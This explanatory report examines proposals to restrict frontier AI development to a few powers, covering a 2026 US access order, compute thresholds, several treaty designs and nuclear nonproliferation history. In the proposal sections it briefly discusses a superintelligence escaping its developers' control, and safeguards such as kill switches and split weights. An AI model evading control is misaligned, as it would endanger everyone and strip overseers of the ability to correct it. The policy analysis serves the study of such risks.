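# Could Frontier AI Development Be Restricted to a Few Trusted Powers While They Keep Advancing?

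## What does restricting frontier AI to a few powers mean?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Only a small number of companies can build one, most of them American or Chinese. Some proposals would let a few states or companies (the members) keep developing frontier models and bar everyone else (the non-members) from doing so. The idea draws on nuclear nonproliferation, the policy of stopping nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the states that already have them.

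The United States did something similar on a small scale in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for all customers. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved their access on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. The order restricted the use of two finished models, so Anthropic could keep training new ones. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists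 among that month's flagships.

For almost three weeks, most of the world lost access to a model while its developer stayed free to build the next one. Could a government or group of governments make that arrangement last, and would the developer keep improving its models if they did?

### From chips to release

Developers train a frontier model in data centres full of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which run together for months. The total calculation that goes into a model is its training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives about 2×10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. One H100 does at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need more than 600 years to train GPT-4.

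Developers therefore need tens of thousands of chips, and purchases on that scale are hard to hide. The supply chain is also narrow. Belfield notes that at many steps only one to three companies can do the work, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods watched by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (the states that coordinate nuclear export controls). Writing in 2024, Belfield assumed that better models would keep needing more compute, and acknowledged that the argument weakens if better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less.

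Training begins with pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for completing tasks, until it is useful as an assistant or an agent. The result is a set of files containing the weights. Theft is a major worry because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

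A company's own staff usually get a new model first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Much of the work models do internally is programming, including for the next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. Using AI models to build more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement, which in its full form would involve no humans.

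Release, which means making the model available to people outside the company, comes last and can take several forms. The company can keep the model on servers it controls and let everybody, or only approved customers, send it requests. It can also publish the weights, making an open-weight model that nobody can take back. A company can release the same model in two ways at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public got Fable, with strong safeguards, and a small number of partners got Mythos, with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity.

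A government could step in at any of these points. It could also bypass a developer it couldn't persuade, because it might still have leverage over the companies that rent the developer its hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

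### Use, training and internal work

"Restricting frontier AI" can mean limiting who may use a model, who may train one, or what a permitted developer may do with its own models internally. Each of these limits can exist without the others.

The June order restricted the use of models. An earlier American rule, which dates from January 2025 and which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered exports of weights. The June order went further by treating remote access to a model as an export even though no weights changed hands, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A softer restriction followed two weeks later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access to the company's new model "customer by customer", as Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable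 treatment*. Rules like these reduce a developer's revenue but leave it with its chips, researchers and weights. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research. If OpenAI lost most of its users, it would still have the research half, at least for as long as it could pay to rent it.

A rule about training applies earlier in the process. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually approve frontier training runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Under such a rule, a non-member could not build a frontier model but might still buy access to one. In the closest existing example, Anthropic has voluntarily delayed pretraining its own next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers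 intend). Its current models stay available throughout the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Customers would probably never notice a rule about how a company uses its models internally. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei wants a stronger rule in law. His outline for legislation, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, includes risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. Without such a rule, a company could cancel every public release and still use its best model to develop the next one.

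A pause in release is easy to confuse with a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes Amodei's announcement as a pause in general release, whereas Rojas and Gangwar describe a delay in pretraining. Both descriptions may be fair, since a model that starts training later will normally come out later. But if Anthropic had paused only the release, it could still have trained the new model on schedule and used it in-house.

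The three kinds of rule sometimes affect one another. A customer with access to a strong model can train a weaker one on its outputs (distillation), so a loose rule about use can undermine a strict one about training. A rule about users can also restrict the developer's own staff if some of them are foreign. This happened at Anthropic in June, until the 26th, when the Commerce Department exempted the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

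### Who counts as trusted

Advocates of a restricted regime tend to say that frontier AI should stay in trusted hands. They mean quite different things by it.

In Belfield's alliance-based version, the United States and its allies would set up a joint public-private project and carry out frontier training runs together at heavily guarded sites. Amodei puts more weight on democracy. In the September essay described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with global coordination as a further step. American allies and democracies overlap a lot, but India is a democracy without being a US treaty ally, and the United States also has close partners that aren't democracies, such as the United Arab Emirates.

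Trust can also depend on whether a developer can stop someone from stealing its model weights. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached level three, where it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and stopping a capable state would require a higher level still. No developer in any country would then have qualified for membership by that test.

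In practice, "trusted" has mostly meant approved by someone with authority. The Commerce Department's June exemption went to "certain trusted partners", and Anthropic described the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Companies also do their own vetting. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. A trusted partner in this sense may use a model that the public can't, but it gets no right to build one, so many organisations could be trusted partners even if very few were allowed to develop frontier AI.

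The least flattering possibility is that the trusted powers are whoever is already ahead. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed regulatory framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those thresholds determine who must submit to audits and don't bar anyone from developing AI. But a government that used similar criteria to grant permits would keep the current leaders in place.

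A lot therefore depends on who chooses the trusted powers. So far the American executive branch has mainly done so, and Hashim complains that it acted without any defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. Its choices also haven't followed alliances. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet the June order, as Anthropic describes it, made no exception for British nationals. China would presumably reject any list Washington drew up. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

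### The frontier in December 2026

Three American companies lead: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls the frontier largely a contest among them, and all three brought out new top models in November (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the last of the Gemini 4 series). Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belong to the same group if one goes by computing power. Epoch AI estimates what each had at its disposal at the end of 2025, in units equal to one H100 chip:

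| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The totals are surely higher a year later. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

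Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. American companies also control much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world total, and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. A restricted regime would therefore start from a very favourable position on chip ownership.

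The US lead in models is less secure. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. China also has many more companies in the race. Gul counts dozens with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan, a food-delivery company that entered in June.

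Rankings based on user votes show a similar pattern. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic held the whole top ten in mid-November on Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and pick the better one. It also reports that the highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd. OpenAI had no model in that top ten, so the ranking is a rough guide at best. In the separate ranking for web development, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth.

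### The two claims to test

The case for restricting frontier AI to a few powers depends on two claims. The first is that members can keep non-members from getting the chips, weights and methods for long enough to matter. The second is that members would keep advancing after excluding others, even with fewer customers and less outside scrutiny. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, members might protect their lead but stop making progress.

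People also disagree about whether the second claim would be good news. Amodei sees continued progress as part of the purpose, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Stix and colleagues are more worried, arguing that a company whose models can automate AI research could pull further ahead of its rivals and might cut back on releases to protect its lead. Power could then build up inside a few companies without governments or the public noticing. They think a growing number of systems, especially the most capable ones, will likely only ever run inside the company that made them.

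## Who would be inside under the main proposals?

Since 2023, several researchers and the head of one AI company have published proposals to limit who may build the most capable AI. Depending on the proposal, those allowed to build it would be one international laboratory, the United States and its allies, or the United States and China.

Nearly all the designs refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all of that work.

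### One project for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international institution that alone could train models above some compute limit, but they don't give a number for the limit. Any country could sign the treaty, and every signatory would prohibit such training on its own territory.

Enforcement would start with the cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers, since they already track the size of training runs. Governments would order them to block any run over the limit. Later the members would keep a register of AI chips. They would refuse to export chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

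Progress inside MAGIC would be deliberately slow. Staff would begin with the largest existing models, such as GPT-4, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. Then they would try to build slightly more capable ones. If they couldn't prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The early products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and general-purpose systems would come later. All signatories would share the discoveries and eventually the profits.

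Signing the treaty wouldn't by itself get a country's scientists into the laboratory, and most members would get a share of the benefits without learning how to build the models. MAGIC's researchers would work in separate compartments on computers cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for leaking. Hausenloy and colleagues want results vetted before they are shared, even with researchers from member states. Their concern is that if MAGIC found a way to get the same capability from a much smaller model, someone outside could apply the method to a very large one and end up with something far more powerful.

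The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a faster and more exclusive version, "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he suggests nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan matters even more to that supply chain, but MacAskill leaves it off the founders' list to make China more likely to join. China, other countries and very large companies could buy in later as ordinary members.

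The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. For major decisions, such as when to release a model, the main text requires two-thirds of the votes plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, while the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

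This difference could matter a lot because companies may buy shares but may not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares didn't count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or about 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone under the appendix's rule. Under the main text's rule, it would still need the support of at least five other founders. MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to a kill switch. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, if that proves technically possible.

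In MacAskill's summary, the members ban all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty is less strict. A member could still train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times the compute of GPT-4, if the project approved. Inspectors would have to verify that the model wasn't gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. So a company could perhaps keep training very large models for other purposes, but not models that would help it catch up.

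A non-member would be in good standing if it stayed below the limit and didn't attack members. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise do. Eventually it would build superintelligence. MacAskill accepts that this would speed AI up, but he thinks the trade is worthwhile because a project with a decisive lead could stop for a few months at a dangerous point without being overtaken. Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly for similar reasons, but they want it to move slowly from the start.

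### The United States and its allies

The alliance-based project described earlier is one of four institutions in Belfield's scheme. The others are domestic regulation, an International AI Agency that would set standards and inspect developers, and a Secure Chips Agreement.

The chip agreement copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with international safeguards. Belfield would apply the same rule to the newest AI chips. A country couldn't import them until it met the AI agency's standards, and could then import them in large numbers.

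This is in principle the most open of the designs, since any government could qualify by regulating its developers properly. But Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because the United States and China are rivals, China objects to the existing chip controls, and the US government worries about spying. Belfield also expects complaints from countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips but lack the regulation the agreement would require.

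The chip agreement alone would leave many developers in business, but the allied project would gradually absorb them. Belfield models the project on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies help pay for in return for limited access. The partners would be Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. Washington would probably make the final decisions. The allies could complain or leave, but they would have no formal vote, which gives them less say than the smaller founders have in MacAskill's proposal.

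The project would get the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them, then resell them once it had moved to the next generation, so no government would have to ban private frontier training. Outside companies could still train smaller models or build on the project's models. Participating countries would use the finished models over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country would receive the weights. China would stay out because of the risk of theft, although Belfield thinks the project could share some test results with it to reassure it.

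The United States could also try something like this alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines that scenario without endorsing it. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services needed for national defence. If the government used it to take enough of the country's computing power, nobody else could do a frontier training run. That would amount to a ban without the government nationalising any company. Whether the law allows this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

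Amodei's proposal in "Machines of Loving Grace" is looser than any of these. The essay, which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* dates to October 2024, called for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead for military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing circle of countries in return for their support.

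This proposal is a strategy more than an institution. It has no compute limit, no voting rule, and no body to decide which countries count as democracies. In Amodei's follow-up essay, the only restraint on members is that they should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents, which is how The Decoder summarises the essay's central demand. Limits on the pace of development came later, in his 2026 essays.

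In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China, because only the machines would win a race to AGI. If he is right, keeping chips from adversaries doesn't remove the main danger, which is that the coalition could lose control of what it builds.

### Both superpowers inside

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also borrow from nuclear nonproliferation, but they want to keep out terrorists and small pariah states, while the great powers would all stay in. Governments would track high-end chips, stop smugglers, and protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI companies would screen for malicious users, much as firms that make DNA to order refuse requests for known pathogens.

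Under this design, a country is inside if it is strong enough that the others can't shut it out. There is no membership test or treaty. Members would compete economically and militarily, and each would keep whatever it gained. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten sabotage against a country that tried to dominate the rest through AI or risked losing control of it. They treat fully autonomous AI research, one likely trigger for such threats, as the most dangerous route to superintelligence.

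"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a single project. It argues mainly against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which it says China would try to stop before completion. But it also classes an international consortium as a less popular variant of the same "monopoly strategy." MacAskill's project, with its 52% American share, would presumably look to China much like the American one.

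Some people who write about AI safety hope for a more explicit bargain, in which the United States and China agree that only they may develop dangerous AI and jointly stop everyone else from doing so. They argue that both governments would lose if such systems spread, and that Washington and Moscow cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Each power could run its own programme, and the gains might be large enough to share generously with the rest of the world later.

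So far this is only a hope, with no compute limit, inspectorate or rule for sharing. Its supporters admit that it looks unlikely at present, that governments may notice the danger too late, and that it would concentrate an enormous amount of power. Belfield calls one version, a joint American and Chinese project, neither feasible nor desirable. A two-country deal would also exclude Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and the present chip controls depend on their cooperation.

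### An agreement that stops the members too

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants nobody at the frontier at all. In its draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits on training:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
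- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.
- For models that existed before the agreement, any further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would allow. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. MacAskill's threshold is a thousand times higher than this limit.

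To make the limits enforceable, countries would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster wouldn't be much use for illegal training.

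The draft also restricts research into better training methods and AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in under three years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what now takes a run the size of GPT-4's. A limit on compute would gradually lose its effect unless the research stopped too.

The authors oppose letting even one careful group continue, because they think no group knows how to build superintelligence safely. They think present methods can't reliably give a superintelligent system the goals its developers want, and that a regulator or an international body would have no better idea how to do so than a company. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everyone wherever it came from, so a joint project would carry much the same risk as a private one. They also doubt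 that a pause by a few countries would last. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years.

This argument depends heavily on how hard the control problem is. Someone who thought a well-run project had a good chance of solving it, given time, would have a reason to prefer MAGIC, because it keeps people working on frontier systems. Scher and colleagues don't rule out such work forever, and their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a cautious, globally monitored development project, along with years of demonstrated success in alignment research.

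The draft isn't fully equal either, because the United States and China would be the initial members of its Executive Council and each would have a veto. They would therefore run the regime, as in the two-country bargain, but would have to obey the training limits themselves.

One of its premises is out of date. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, running existing models didn't seem to advance AI research much. It warns that if a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control its use too, which is harder to monitor. Models now write most of the major AI companies' code, so an agreement signed today would probably need those more intrusive controls.

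### The designs side by side

| Design | Who may build frontier models | How members stop others | What happens inside | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international institution | Cloud companies block large runs; chip export controls | Slow work, with proof of safety before each step up | All signatories |
| Intelsat for AGI | Companies hired by a US-led project; others only with its approval | Limit of 10²⁷ FLOP; loss of AI-related trade | Larger training runs, with pauses at dangerous points | Shareholders, and to a lesser extent countries in good standing |
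| Belfield's chip agreement | Developers in countries that meet the safeguards | No exports of the newest chips | Regulated development | Countries that comply |
| Belfield's allied project | The United States, allies and partner companies, jointly | The project gets the newest chips first, perhaps all of them | A bigger training run each generation, if the last went well | Participants, the United States most of all |
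| *Superintelligence Strategy* | The great powers, separately | Chip tracking, guarded weights, screening of users | Competition, short of a bid for dominance | Each state for itself |
| Amodei's 2024 coalition | Democracies | Blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips | Fast scaling | The coalition, then countries that support it |
| US–China bargain | The United States and China | Joint pressure, with no agreed method | Each continues its own work | The two powers, perhaps others later |
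| MIRI's draft agreement | Nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP, with narrow exceptions | Chip inspections, a research ban, sanctions and, if needed, disruption | Existing models stay in use | Parties keep their chips and current AI |

All the designs rely on controlling chips, and most of the authors worry about how long that will work. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their compute limit as algorithms improve. Forethought's draft treaty lets the project adjust its own compute limit. Belfield's institutions depend on better models continuing to need more compute. Only Scher and colleagues try to stop the algorithms from improving, and they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

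Every version also depends on the United States taking part, as a founder, a leader or one of two leading powers. The detailed plans for joint projects rely on many people keeping secrets for years. Most of the designs also assume that excluded countries will accept access to AI, or a share of the profits, instead of building their own.

It is also unclear whether the insiders would still make good progress. MacAskill expects them to go faster at first, because governments can pay for bigger training runs and remove obstacles to building power plants. But he also lists less innovation among the disadvantages of centralising. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably advance safety research faster than one closed laboratory. Belfield thinks the security needed to keep out foreign spies would make it harder to hire and retain researchers, and would slow their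 work. Staff might have to give up their phones and work in windowless rooms, and some foreigners couldn't work there at all. None of these authors estimates how much progress would be lost.

### What the authors concede

Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether their moratorium is politically feasible. They imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national bans, which could later lead to a treaty.

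MacAskill tentatively thinks his project is feasible, but he presents it as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong. He says some of the pressure he imagines allies putting on the US government, such as refusing to supply chipmaking machines, is far outside what is likely now. It would become more plausible if American leaders came to expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, but he thinks they are more likely to see AI as about as important as electricity or the internet. This is partly why he wants the details ready in advance, in case some event suddenly changes the politics.

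Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. The agreement would end the United States' lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and mean giving up useful AI. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about deterrence, which they believe already operates between the superpowers. But they describe coordinating nonproliferation among countries as a "wicked problem", one that needs constant adjustment and has no final solution.

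Belfield examines the trade-off most systematically, ranking private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, and second for security. It comes last for feasibility, behind a national project in second place and private projects, which come first because the companies already exist. MacAskill would prefer that no single country control superintelligence, but he doubts that Washington would join on equal terms, so he makes a similar compromise and gives the United States a majority of the votes.

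## What happened when states tried this with earlier technologies?

Governments have tried before to keep a dangerous technology among a few powers, most seriously with nuclear weapons. Their early attempts failed within a few years. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked much better, although it let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep building them. In the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption software from spreading abroad, with little success.

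A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and bomb-makers usually want about 90%. In the 1940s, enriching uranium that far took enormous factories. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and chemists then have to separate it from the used fuel. Both routes require uranium ore and large industrial plants, so anyone trying to stop a country from building a bomb knows roughly what to watch.

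### How Britain lost its partner

Britain started a serious bomb project before the United States did, but couldn't spare the resources to finish it during the war. On 19 August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt merged the two countries' work. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) barred each country from using the bomb against the other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it on anyone else or to share information about it with third parties. Researchers from the two countries would exchange ideas freely, but a joint committee had to approve any exchange of information about building the large plants. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war.

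In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue atomic cooperation after Japan's defeat unless both decided to stop. Roosevelt died the next spring, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the agreement, apparently because someone had misfiled it, thinking it was about naval guns. In November 1945 President Truman signed a new statement supporting "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. But according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by a State Department adviser, Arneson, when the British wanted help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that he had only meant basic science. Congress then passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which barred sharing nuclear secrets even with allies. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

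In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb anyway, and Britain tested one on 3 October 1952. In the meantime it had some leverage over the United States, because a 1946 arrangement gave it half of the new uranium ore that the two countries obtained. Britain was accumulating more ore than it could use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two countries made a deal that gave the United States most of the ore and reopened information exchange in nine limited areas.

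The United States kept advancing while Britain caught up. A month after the British test, the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957, and Washington agreed to resume sharing the next year, after Britain had shown that it could manage alone. The cutoff delayed Britain by years but didn't prevent it from developing nuclear weapons.

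### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

The United States offered the Soviet Union a plan to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, endorsed the creation of an Atomic Development Authority, which would control the materials and plants needed for atomic weapons everywhere in the world and develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. MAGIC applies much the same idea to AI.

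Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June and added punishments that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and discuss how to check compliance afterwards. The United States wouldn't give up its bombs until adequate controls existed, so each government was asking the other to go first. Neither changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

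A better plan than Baruch's might also have failed. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and his foreign minister condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had known that Truman wouldn't either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. But they point out that, unusually, influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving up its monopoly.

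In the 1940s the United States tried to keep uranium away from the Soviet Union. It had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, which is at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2%. The Americans and British took control of sources in other countries and restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how these measures convinced Western analysts that a Soviet bomb was years away. In October 1946 American intelligence expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

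The analysts had evidence of a large Soviet uranium programme. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Such large amounts of pure calcium were useful only for making uranium metal, and there was enough for perhaps 60 tons of metal a month. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys instead, and decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have the ore for a programme that size. It was already mining usable deposits in the Urals. It also had spies in the American project, captured German scientists, and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

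Poor ore handicapped the Soviet Union, but it compensated by processing more. A country with inferior AI chips can likewise use more of them. But the forecasting mistake may be the more useful warning. In 1948 the analysts assumed that the export controls were working and based their estimate of Soviet progress on that assumption.

### The bargain of 1968

France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy worried publicly in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970, was an attempt to limit the number of nuclear-armed states to five.

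The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Any amendment needs the approval of all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty.

Every other party promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return it keeps the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the countries that have the technology promise to help. The weapon states promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and doesn't limit how many weapons they may build in the meantime.

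The world had a little under 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, most of them American. The total passed 70,000 in the mid-1980s and had fallen to 12,187 by the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The Soviet Union accounted for nearly all the growth after 1968. According to the data site Voronoi (2026), the American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 in the late 1960s, and the Soviet stockpile peaked at over 40,000 about two decades later.

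The later reductions owed a lot to agreements that Washington and Moscow made outside the treaty, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026. The number of warheads available for use has been rising again since 2017, from 9,272 to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The treaty has therefore been a weak limit on the members.

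It looks much better as a limit on everyone else:

| State | First nuclear test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised weapon state |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 1949 | Recognised weapon state |
| Britain | 1952 | Recognised weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Recognised weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Recognised weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined; probably had weapons before 1968 |
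| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | None acknowledged | Built six bombs, dismantled them, joined in 1991 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

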